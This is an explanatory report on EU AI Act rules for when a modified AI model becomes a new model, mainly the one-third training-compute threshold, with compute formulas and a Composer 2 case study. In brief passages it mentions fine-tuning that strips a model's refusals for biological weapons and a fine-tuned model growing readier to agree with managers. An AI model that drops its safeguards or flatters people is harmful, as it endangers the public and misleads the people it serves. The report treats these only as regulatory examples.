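# Legal thresholds for when a modified AI model counts as a new model

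## What the law has to decide when an AI model is changed

AI models usually change after release. Their developers retrain them to fix faults or add skills, and other companies adapt them for hospitals, law offices or call centres. AI laws require the company responsible for a particular model or product to document it, test it and, in some cases, have it assessed before sale. Regulators therefore have to decide whether a changed model is still the old one, covered by the existing paperwork and test results, or counts as a new one. The European Union looks at how much computing the change took in one class of cases, and at how the change affects legal compliance in another. Some US states have written their own rules. Aviation and medical-device regulators have dealt with much the same problem for decades.

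### How developers make and change a model

A present-day AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and large models have billions of them or more. A program combines the weights with an input, such as a typed question, through a fixed sequence of arithmetic (the model's architecture) to produce an output, such as an answer. The weights start out random. A training program then compares the model's output with a target, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times.

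Pre-training is the large first training run that gives a model its general abilities. In it, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a vast collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data, such as a few thousand good answers to legal questions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely, without using target answers. Developers use it to teach skills, such as solving mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and conduct, such as declining to help build a weapon.

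Distillation is hard to classify legally. A developer trains one model (the student), often a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can behave much like the teacher without sharing any of its weights, so it is not obvious that the developer has "modified" a model.

The usual measure of how much training went into a model is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations the training took. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a systemic-risk model, the class with the most demanding obligations. A chip doing 10^15 useful operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would take about twelve days. Training compute appeals to regulators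 in large part because a company can estimate it before anyone has tested the model.

### Models and the systems around them

Some changes do not alter the model's weights. A company can rewrite the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, connect it to a search engine or a patient database, or filter its output. Users may notice these changes more than they would notice fine-tuning. Whether they count as changes to the model depends on where the model ends and the surrounding system begins, and the legal texts give little guidance on that.

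Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Many of the 43 define a model only by its place inside a system, or define a special kind of model without first defining the general one. The AI Act, for example, defines a general-purpose AI model but not an AI model. Most of the regulatory definitions derive from a few sources, chiefly OECD documents and a well-known textbook. The definitions also differ on what sort of thing a model is. Some describe an artifact, the weights and architecture produced by training, while others describe a representation of something in the outside world, which Sun and colleagues think is a poor fit for current language models.

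Their own proposal, for systems built on neural networks, defines the model as the trained parameters (the weights) plus the architecture, and the system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under that definition, fine-tuning changes the model, while new standing instructions or a new filter change only the system. This seems a sensible place to draw the line, though no legislature has adopted it. Some cases are still hard to classify. Many companies, for example, fine-tune by training a small add-on set of weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original file unchanged. The adapter consists of trained parameters, so it appears to be part of the model, but it can be attached and detached like any other component of a system.

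Real disputes have depended on the boundary between a model and the system built around it. In a Chinese case that the same paper describes, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault in the components they had built around the model, not in the model itself. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data behind the model GPT-3.5, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. Those disclosures changed the system but left any personal data the weights had absorbed in place.

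### Changes in ability and changes in tendency

A round of training can change what a model is able to do, which is a capability change, or what it tends to do or pursue, which this report calls an alignment-relevant change. Either change can happen without the other. For example, a model may be able to write malicious software but refuse to do so. Fine-tuning that removes the refusal changes the model's tendency but not its ability. A model may also become much better at chemistry without changing how it answers dangerous questions.

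Testers also measure capabilities and tendencies differently. They measure a capability by trying to get the model's best performance, but to measure a tendency they have to watch what the model does when it could do otherwise, over a range of situations, including ones where it has no sign that anyone is testing it. Measuring tendencies is harder, and a good score on a capability test is no substitute for it.

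### What a test result covers

A safety test measures one version of a model, meaning a particular set of weights with particular instructions and tools. Testers give that version a few hundred or a few thousand tasks and count the outcomes. Suppose it refuses 98 percent of requests for help with a poison. After more training that rate may change, and nobody will know whether it has until somebody tests the model again.

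Developers change models often, and thorough tests take a lot of skilled work, so it is hard to repeat every test after every change. The rule for when a changed model counts as new therefore also determines how long anyone may rely on a test result. A company can keep using the old result until a change makes the model count as new, and then the old result is no longer enough.

Whether a changed AI model counts as a new model involves three separate questions: who is responsible for it (the original developer or whoever changed it), which legal duties start again, and which tests have to be repeated. A regulator could treat the model as new for any one of these purposes but not for the others.

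EU law on ordinary products, on which the AI Act partly builds, already somewhat separates the question of who is responsible for a changed product from the question of whether its old test results still hold. Under the European Commission's general guidance, a product that someone has overhauled or changed in important ways after it went into use may count as a new product. The person who made the changes then legally becomes its manufacturer and takes on all of a manufacturer's duties, but need not repeat tests on aspects of the product that the changes did not affect.

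A hypothetical case shows how far the answers can diverge for AI. A hospital software firm downloads an open model (one whose developer has published its weights) and fine-tunes it on hospital staffing documents. It sells the fine-tuned model as an assistant that answers employees' questions about leave and rotas. A year later, the firm uses the same fine-tuned weights to add a feature that ranks applicants for nursing jobs.

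Although the fine-tuning changed the model, the original developer very probably remains its legal provider. The Commission's guidelines set the indicative threshold for a change of provider at a third of the original training compute, and a job of this size uses far less. The firm is the provider of the assistant, though it has few duties for an assistant that answers rota questions. The ranking feature changed no weights, but it brings the firm under the Act's heavier regulation because recruitment software counts as high-risk. The firm would have to document and assess the product as a high-risk system.

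Neither of these lines determines when tests are needed. The need arose mostly when the firm fine-tuned the model, because the developer's published results no longer described the weights the firm was using. The model may have learned the abbreviations of nursing qualifications from the firm's documents, which is a change in capability. It may also have become readier to agree with whatever a manager seems to want. That change is relevant to alignment, and a test of the model's knowledge of staffing rules would miss it. The ranking feature then creates a need for further tests, such as tests of fairness between applicants, that nobody had reason to run before.

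### The two tracks of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, has one set of duties for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and another for high-risk AI systems. A company can be subject to one or both sets of duties, and each has a different legal test for changes.

Under the AI Act's rules for models, every provider must document certain information for authorities or for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of systemic-risk models must also address large-scale dangers such as chemical and biological incidents, offensive hacking and loss of control over the AI. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already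 on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so for some of them the deadline also depends on whether an update makes a new model.

The Commission could do little about a breach in the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate, order corrections and impose fines, according to Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law-firm briefing that also lists the power to obtain access to a model to evaluate it. The Commission can also require a provider to take a model off the market, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

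The high-risk rules apply to uses and products rather than models. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as exam scoring, CV-sorting for recruitment, credit scoring and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Before it is sold, such a system must go through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the legal requirements.

None of this binds anyone yet. The main high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices.

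The postponement comes with a grace period, under which a high-risk system already on the market before its start date stays outside these rules until its design undergoes "significant changes". If at least one unit was lawfully on sale before that date, the provider may keep selling units of the same type and model without new certification for as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the hospital firm launches its ranking feature in 2027 and leaves it alone, it may have no obligations under these rules for years, provided its customers are private hospitals. If it changes the design significantly in 2028, it must meet all the requirements, including the conformity assessment. This gives providers an incentive to leave old software unchanged, which is not always safe.

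Under the European Union's amending regulation, when someone takes over responsibility for an AI system by changing it, the earlier provider stops being the provider of that system. The earlier provider must still hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

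A separate provision requires companies that supply a model for use inside a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, except those that supply general-purpose models. A firm that downloaded its model from a public website would probably struggle to get such an agreement, because the developer may not know the firm exists.

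Supervision is divided along similar lines. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, also supervises systems whose provider built the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office would therefore supervise the hospital firm's model, and a national authority would supervise its ranking feature. That authority may not be ready, since by March 2026 only eight member states had reportedly notified the Commission of their single point of contact for market surveillance.

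The AI Office was quick to use its powers over models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that several dozen companies received them. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and came a few weeks after a run of security incidents at large AI laboratories. The AI Office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their additional duties.

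Mätzler infers from the requests that the Office expects companies to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for a general-purpose model and for systemic risk. For a company that has heavily retrained someone else's model, this includes checking whether the change was large enough to make the company a provider.

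## The EU's one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model

Section 3.2 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contains the rule for that check. It runs to twelve paragraphs, numbered 60 to 71, and fills a gap in the AI Act. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, acknowledges that general-purpose AI models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but no article lays down when the company that did the modifying becomes a provider. The Commission's position is that it does so only if the change is significant, and the one-third threshold is its usual sign of that. (Several cross-references in the published text are wrong. The one-third criterion is in paragraph 63, for example, although paragraph 67 places it in paragraph 60.)

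### Who counts as a downstream modifier

A downstream modifier is anyone who changes a general-purpose AI model, other than the original provider or someone acting for it. If the original provider hires a contractor to fine-tune its model, the contractor's work counts as the provider's own. The definition applies whether or not the modifier also builds the model into a product.

A company that downloads a model's weights and trains them on its own machines is clearly the one modifying the model. It is harder to tell who the modifier is when the original developer keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning through an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the developer's. The customer chooses the training examples, but the developer runs the training on its own computers and stores the result. In a footnote, the European Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment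 and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, giving fine-tuning through an API as its example.

The Commission does not say outright who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API. The natural reading is that the developer does, because it controls the weights, and that the fine-tuned version stays part of the developer's own model. This makes some sense, because the developer can inspect the fine-tuning job, refuse it and test the result. But two customers who run the same job on the same data could then end up in different legal positions if one uses an API and the other downloads the weights.

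### The test and the fraction

Under paragraph 62, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it has significantly changed the model's generality (roughly, the range of tasks it can do competently), capabilities or systemic risk. A significant change in any one of the three is enough, but the Commission does not define "significant".

Paragraph 63 adds an indicative criterion that is easier to apply. Under it, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification took more than a third as many operations as training the original model.

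The European Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model enough that authorities and companies building on it may need to know about the change. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of data, which is relevant to the copyright policy and the public summary of training content. For systemic-risk models, it further expects that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the resulting change in risk. The Commission cites no measurements to show that changes become significant near a third rather than a tenth or a half.

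It does explain why the threshold is relative. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. Suppose two companies fine-tune on the same documents, one using a model with 10 billion weights and the other a model with 100 billion. The second job takes about ten times as much compute, although the companies did the same thing. Dividing by the compute of the original removes the model's size from the comparison. If N is the number of weights, and the modification is ordinary training that updates all of them, then:

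M / C ≈ (N × new data) / (N × original data) = new data / original data

In that simple case, a modifier crosses the one-third threshold if it trains on more than a third as much data as the original developer did. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), the modifier would need to use more than 5 trillion. The Commission particularly wanted to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models, as a lower absolute threshold might seem to do.

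A relative threshold has an odd effect for the largest models. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, one third is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the amount at which the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. A company could use several times the systemic-risk threshold to retrain such a model and still not count as a provider under the indicative criterion.

The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, also describes the threshold as quite high. Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The smallest models that normally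 count as general-purpose took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and a third of that is roughly 70,000 times the compute used in this fine-tuning example.

The one-third figure is only evidence about whether a change is significant. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, accordingly treats significant change as the "core materiality test" and the fraction as a rule of thumb. The European Commission is less careful on its question-and-answer page about the guidelines, where its wording makes the fraction sound like the whole rule. It states there that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

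The difference matters when a change uses little compute but has a large effect. Suppose a company fine-tunes a systemic-risk model using a thousandth of the original training compute, and the model stops refusing to help with biological weapons. The company is far below the one-third threshold, but it has arguably made a significant change in systemic risk.

The Commission also uses a compute threshold to define a general-purpose AI model, and there the guidelines expressly allow exceptions in both directions. Section 3.2 has no matching paragraph. The stronger reading is probably that it didn't need one, because the criterion is only "indicative" and the guidelines require a case-by-case assessment throughout. A company could still argue that the omission was deliberate, and the question-and-answer page would support that argument.

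### When the original compute is unknown

Many developers do not publish their training compute, so paragraph 64 has fallback thresholds for a modifier that cannot be expected to know the original model's figure and cannot estimate it. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

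Suppose two companies modify a model that was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and each uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to do so. The first company knows the original model's training compute, so its threshold is 10^26 FLOP. The second does not know this figure and cannot estimate it, so its threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is thirty times lower. Only the second company becomes a provider, although both made the same modification.

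The guidelines settle both of these numbers, but they don't specify how hard a company must try to estimate the original compute or how accurate its estimate must be. A rough estimate would be enough in this example, because a company that spent 5 × 10^24 FLOP only has to establish that the original took at least three times as much, 1.5 × 10^25, and the true figure is twenty times that. The guidelines also contain no rule for cases where the original developer publishes its figure later. The company could then argue that it had never made a significant change, but it might already have notified the Commission and set up a compliance programme.

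For a systemic-risk model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the fallback threshold is always lower than a third of the model's actual training compute, so a modifier never benefits from not knowing the figure. A model without systemic risk may have taken anything up to 10^25 FLOP, so the fallback can be a hundred times lower than a third of the actual figure. Modifiers have good reason to ask for the figure, but no clear right to it. The European Commission's summary of the documentation duties lists computational resources among the things a provider must record for the authorities, but not among those it must tell companies that build on the model.

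The fallbacks depend on thresholds that can change. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines, reports that the Commission had floated 10^22 FLOP as the threshold for general-purpose models. If it had kept that figure, the fallback for ordinary models would be ten times lower. By July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the final threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

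There is more pressure to change the 10^25 threshold. Article 51 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that the Commission had not committed to a change by April and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the fallback for systemic-risk models would rise to 3.3 × 10^25 without any amendment to the guidelines.

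### What a modifier must do once it is a provider

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties cover only its own changes. This follows recital 109 of the Act, which suggests that the provider can comply by adding information about the modification, including new sources of training data, to the existing documentation. The copyright policy and the summary of training content also need to cover only the data used in the modification. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A provider that releases the modified model under a free and open-source licence and meets the related conditions is exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but not from the copyright policy or the summary.

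If the original is a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the modified version is one too. The new provider must then meet all the duties for such models, including risk assessment, model evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Paragraphs 70 and 71 do not limit these duties to the modification. Such a limit would be hard to apply, since a company cannot easily assess whether its training made a model dangerous without assessing the resulting model.

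The company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It reports its compute to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate. It may argue that the model does not present systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt the model. A small difference in compute can therefore decide whether a company has all of the duties for the model or none.

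### Legal force and possible revisions

The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that departs from them should expect to have to defend its reading of the Act. The guidelines do not bind courts either, so a company below the one-third threshold could still lose if a judge found that it had changed the model significantly.

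The July 2025 version of the guidelines probably still stands, although the Commission has undertaken to review them when experience or technology requires it, and conflicting dates in one source have raised doubt about whether it already has. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm update of 30 July 2026, dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and to 28 April 2026 in another. The first date is probably a slip for 18 July 2025. The April date is harder to explain, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the download page for the text, gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and mentions no later version. Mayer Brown also gives the same 10^23 threshold as the 2025 text and mentions no change to the rule for modifiers.

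### Passing 10^25 FLOP while staying under a third

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model, which is too little for the model to be presumed to carry systemic risk. Another company then modifies it using 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a third of the original compute (about 2.67 × 10^24). The two amounts total 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough for the presumption. The presumption depends on cumulative compute, and the annex to the guidelines requires a company that starts from existing weights to count the compute that went into them.

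The modified model thus appears to be a systemic-risk model without an obvious provider. The company that modified it does not count as a provider under the indicative criterion. The original developer is not responsible for the extra training either, because the Commission's lifecycle rule covers only work done by a provider or on its behalf. Paragraphs 70 and 71 do not apply, since they concern originals that were already systemic-risk models.

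The modifier would be wise to treat itself as the provider. The presumption comes from the Act, which outranks the guidelines, and taking a model over the statutory threshold for systemic risk looks like a significant change in systemic risk, whatever fraction of the original compute the modification used. However, Article 51 classifies models but does not assign responsibility for them. A company that had relied on the Commission's public statements about the one-third threshold could also fairly object if the Commission fined it.

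The problem arises only when the original model's training compute is between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because the original must be below 10^25 and the original plus a third of itself must be above it. This range is narrow, but many models could fall in it, and the guidelines do not settle who would be responsible for their modified versions.

### Three modifiers in a row

Suppose training a model took 10^24 FLOP and three unrelated companies then modify it in turn. Each starts from the previous company's version and uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 30 percent of the original amount. Training the final model has taken 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and the three modifiers contributed 47 percent of it.

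None of the three companies reaches a third, so none is a provider under the indicative criterion. It is unclear whether "the original model" means the developer's model or the version that each company received, but the result is the same either way. Measured against the compute behind the version it received, the second company used 23 percent and the third 19 percent. The second company would pass the threshold only if it had to add the first company's compute to its own, and the guidelines do not require that.

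The underlying test gives a less certain answer. The third company's version may differ greatly from the developer's model but only modestly from the one it received, and the guidelines do not specify which comparison counts. Holding the third company responsible for changes that two other companies made would be harsh, especially since an ordinary modifier's duties cover only its own modification.

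This result holds only if the companies act independently. If one firm hired all three as contractors, they would be doing the whole modification on its behalf, which would put it at 90 percent. A firm that split its own training into three rounds would probably have to add them up, because otherwise the threshold would be easy to avoid, but paragraph 63 refers only to "the modification" and has no rule on rounds. A chain of modifications can also produce the previous problem, since three additions of 30 percent to an original of 6 × 10^24 FLOP bring the total to 1.14 × 10^25.

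### Composer 2

At least one commercial modification appears to have passed the threshold by a wide margin. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes software for writing code, released a coding model called Composer 2. Users noticed references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the total compute and Cursor's own training for the rest.

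If that is right, Cursor used about three times the original compute, or nine times the one-third threshold. The figure deserves some caution because Robinson gave it after users had pressed Cursor about the references to Kimi, when the company had an interest in stressing its own share. Outsiders also cannot check the ratio without a count of operations for each part.

Other evidence is consistent with a very large modification. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a long stage of further training on mostly code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) that updated all the model's weights. Moonshot also referred to Cursor's "high-compute RL training" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces.

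It is also unclear what compute Robinson counted. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, and the guidelines define training compute in their own way, which may exclude some of what Cursor included. But it seems unlikely that this would bring the modification below the threshold, since about 89 percent of Cursor's reported share would have to be excluded to reduce it from three times the original model's compute to a third.

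Cursor's next version, Composer 2.5, exceeds the threshold by even more. It was released in May 2026 and starts from the same version of Kimi K2.5. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share of the total compute at 85 percent, which would be 5.7 times the compute used for Kimi K2.5, or 17 times the threshold.

The test in paragraph 62 supports the same conclusion as the fraction. Some researchers have argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. To check this, Cursor's researchers measured the model's average performance and its best result over several attempts at each problem. Both rose during training, which they take as a sign that the model learned to solve more problems and solved the same ones more consistently. This is evidence of a change in capabilities, though it comes from the company's own tests.

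Cursor is fairly clearly the modifier. Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's platform under a commercial partnership, but Cursor designed the training for its own product, and Fireworks looks like a contractor. Nothing suggests that Cursor was acting on Moonshot's behalf.

Composer 2 probably counts as a general-purpose model, although Cursor might argue that it doesn't because it specialises in coding. The European Commission excludes models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech or playing chess. Composer 2 has a wider range of abilities, including reading instructions in ordinary language, writing plans, searching the web and answering questions.

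Cursor is very probably the provider of the modified model, assuming it offers Composer 2 to customers in the EU. At a minimum, it would have to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the data it added and appoint a representative in the EU.

Cursor's duties could be much heavier than that if Composer 2's total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight used, its training took about 1.9 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If Moonshot trained it on more than about 13 trillion tokens and Cursor then quadrupled the total compute, Composer 2 would pass that threshold. That many tokens would not be unusual for a model of this size. Kimi K2.5 alone would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach it.

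Composer 2 may therefore be a systemic-risk model by presumption even if the model it came from is not. Unlike the company in the earlier example, Cursor is well over the one-third threshold, so it would almost certainly be the company that has to notify the Commission. Cursor could try to rebut the presumption by showing that Composer 2 does not match the most advanced models, but its case would be weaker because the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes the model as a "frontier-level coding model".

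### Who is responsible below the threshold

Most modifiers stay well below the one-third threshold. Lawyers describe the rule's allocation of responsibility in different ways. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) says the Act does not settle who is responsible for a modified model, and treats a modification above a third as enough to create a "new" model. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) reads the guidelines as taking a "distributive approach", in which each company answers for its own contribution, and notes that the Commission seems to avoid expressly calling the result a new model. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a qualifying modification as transferring obligations from the original provider to the modifier.

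Each description has some support. Recital 97 refers to "new models", and the European Commission uses similar language on its question-and-answer page, but Section 3.2 refers throughout to "the modified general-purpose AI model". A transfer is the hardest description to reconcile with the guidelines if it means that the original provider is released. Under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, the original provider loses that status when someone else takes over the system, but the guidelines contain no similar rule for models. Moonshot presumably remains the provider of Kimi K2.5 whatever Cursor does with its own version.

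Whether a modified model is described as a new model or the old one could affect deadlines, because models released before August 2025 have extra time to comply. A company that heavily modifies one of these models in 2026 must comply at once if the result is a new model, but can argue that it has the extra time if the result is still the old one. Section 3.2 does not address this.

A company that modifies a model using less than a third of the model's original training compute is normally not a provider of the model. On a distributive reading, where each provider is responsible only for its own contribution, nobody is then responsible for the modifier's. Arguably, the original provider is. The Commission makes large modifiers responsible partly because the original provider could not reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk, which implies that it can be expected to foresee smaller changes.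 On this argument, a developer that publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model should consider in its own risk assessment that someone may train away the model's refusals with little compute.

That argument supports a duty to assess the kinds of modification that people are likely to make, but the developer could not test every modified version and will usually not know that most of them exist. The argument also concerns only systemic-risk models. In the earlier example of the hospital software firm, the model rules do not require either the developer or the firm to test or document the fine-tuned version.

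A company that modifies a model can become its provider even if it stays below the threshold. According to paragraph 59, this happens if the original developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU from the distribution and use of its model, and the company nevertheless builds the model into a product for the EU market. The rule applies regardless of how much compute the company used, even if it never changed the weights. Since the company would be the provider of the whole model, it presumably could not limit its documentation to its own changes. It therefore makes sense for anyone planning to fine-tune an open model for European customers to check the licence before calculating the compute.

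The guidelines apply only to the AI Act. A company that is not a provider under the one-third rule may still be liable under other EU or national law for harm its modified model causes.

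## How to estimate the compute of a modification

To apply the one-third rule, a modifier needs to know the training compute of the original model and of its own changes. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes two ways to estimate these, one based on the model and its data and the other on the chips used. A modifier may use either method, or any other that is accurate enough. (The definition of training compute is in paragraph 118, although the main text refers readers to paragraph 115.)

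### The two formulas

The first formula works for most ordinary language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. For one model in the annex, the Commission multiplies 61 billion tokens by 164 because the developer went through them 164 times. The formula multiplies by 6 because running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

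The second formula starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average fraction of that peak the chips achieved. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so U is well below 1. The Commission assumes a U of 50 percent in its examples.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. The first formula gives:

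C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Another company that trains all of this model's weights would reach it after 5 trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, which is already a large collection of documents for most businesses, uses 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/50,000 of the threshold.

The hardware formula converts these amounts into chip time. The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip, so at 50 percent utilisation one chip does about 4.9 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, the fine-tuning job would take one H100 about a day, and reaching the threshold would take a thousand H100s about seven weeks.

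Some models, such as Kimi K2.5, use only part of their weights for each token. For these models, P in the first formula should be the number of weights in use. Counting all of Kimi's weights would overstate its compute by a factor of about 32. The Commission offers the formula only for "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. For other models, it has a more general version that multiplies the number of passes through the model by the number of operations in each pass.

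The formula also underestimates compute when the training texts are very long. It leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. For a typical 70-billion-parameter model, this work is negligible at a few thousand tokens but can increase the total by about half at 100,000. The Commission's footnote on long texts seems to contain a mistake. It compares the length of the text with the number of parameters, but the 2020 paper it cites, by Kaplan and colleagues, uses the model's width, which is a far smaller number. Taken literally, the footnote would never rule out the formula for any real language model. A modifier that trains on long chains of reasoning would get a better estimate from the hardware formula.

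### What goes into the count

The European Commission defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, and for determining whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute, which in principle covers everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples only for the cumulative count, so the last column of this table is partly inference.

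| Compute spent on | Cumulative count | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps that update the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | Probably not |
| Training other weights that go into the model, for example by merging | Yes | Unclear |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | No |
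| Training reward models, which score attempts in reinforcement learning | No | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | No |

Synthetic data is text generated by a model for use in training. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the cumulative count includes the compute used to generate all 100, because the company needed them all to find the 10. The count excludes failed experiments because, in the Commission's view, they improve the model only through what people learn from them.

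The 70-billion-weight model is below 10^25 FLOP, so the narrower count normally applies to it. But a company that modifies it also has to check whether the modified model passes 10^25 FLOP, which requires the cumulative count. The company should therefore keep both counts from the start.

Developers can merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no compute, but the Commission wants the training behind both sets of weights included. Suppose a company averages the 70-billion-weight model with another party's fine-tuned version of it. If the company counts the full history of the second set of weights, the modification comes to 100 percent of the original compute. If it leaves out the pre-training that the two versions share, it counts only the other party's fine-tuning, perhaps 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP. The second method is surely the sensible one, but the annex has no rule that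 requires developers to exclude shared pre-training.

### Adapters, reinforcement learning and distillation

When a company trains only a small adapter (a low-rank adapter, for example) and leaves the original weights fixed, the compute is about 4 × P × D, where P is the number of weights in the original model and D is the number of training tokens. Every token still passes through all the original weights, and so do the calculations that determine how to adjust the adapter. The company saves only the work of calculating changes to the fixed weights, which is about two of the six operations per weight per token. For a model with 70 billion weights and 100 million training tokens, the total is about 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 75,000 times below the threshold. Putting the size of a 200-million-weight adapter into the 6 × P × D formula would give 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP, which understates the compute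 by a factor of more than 200.

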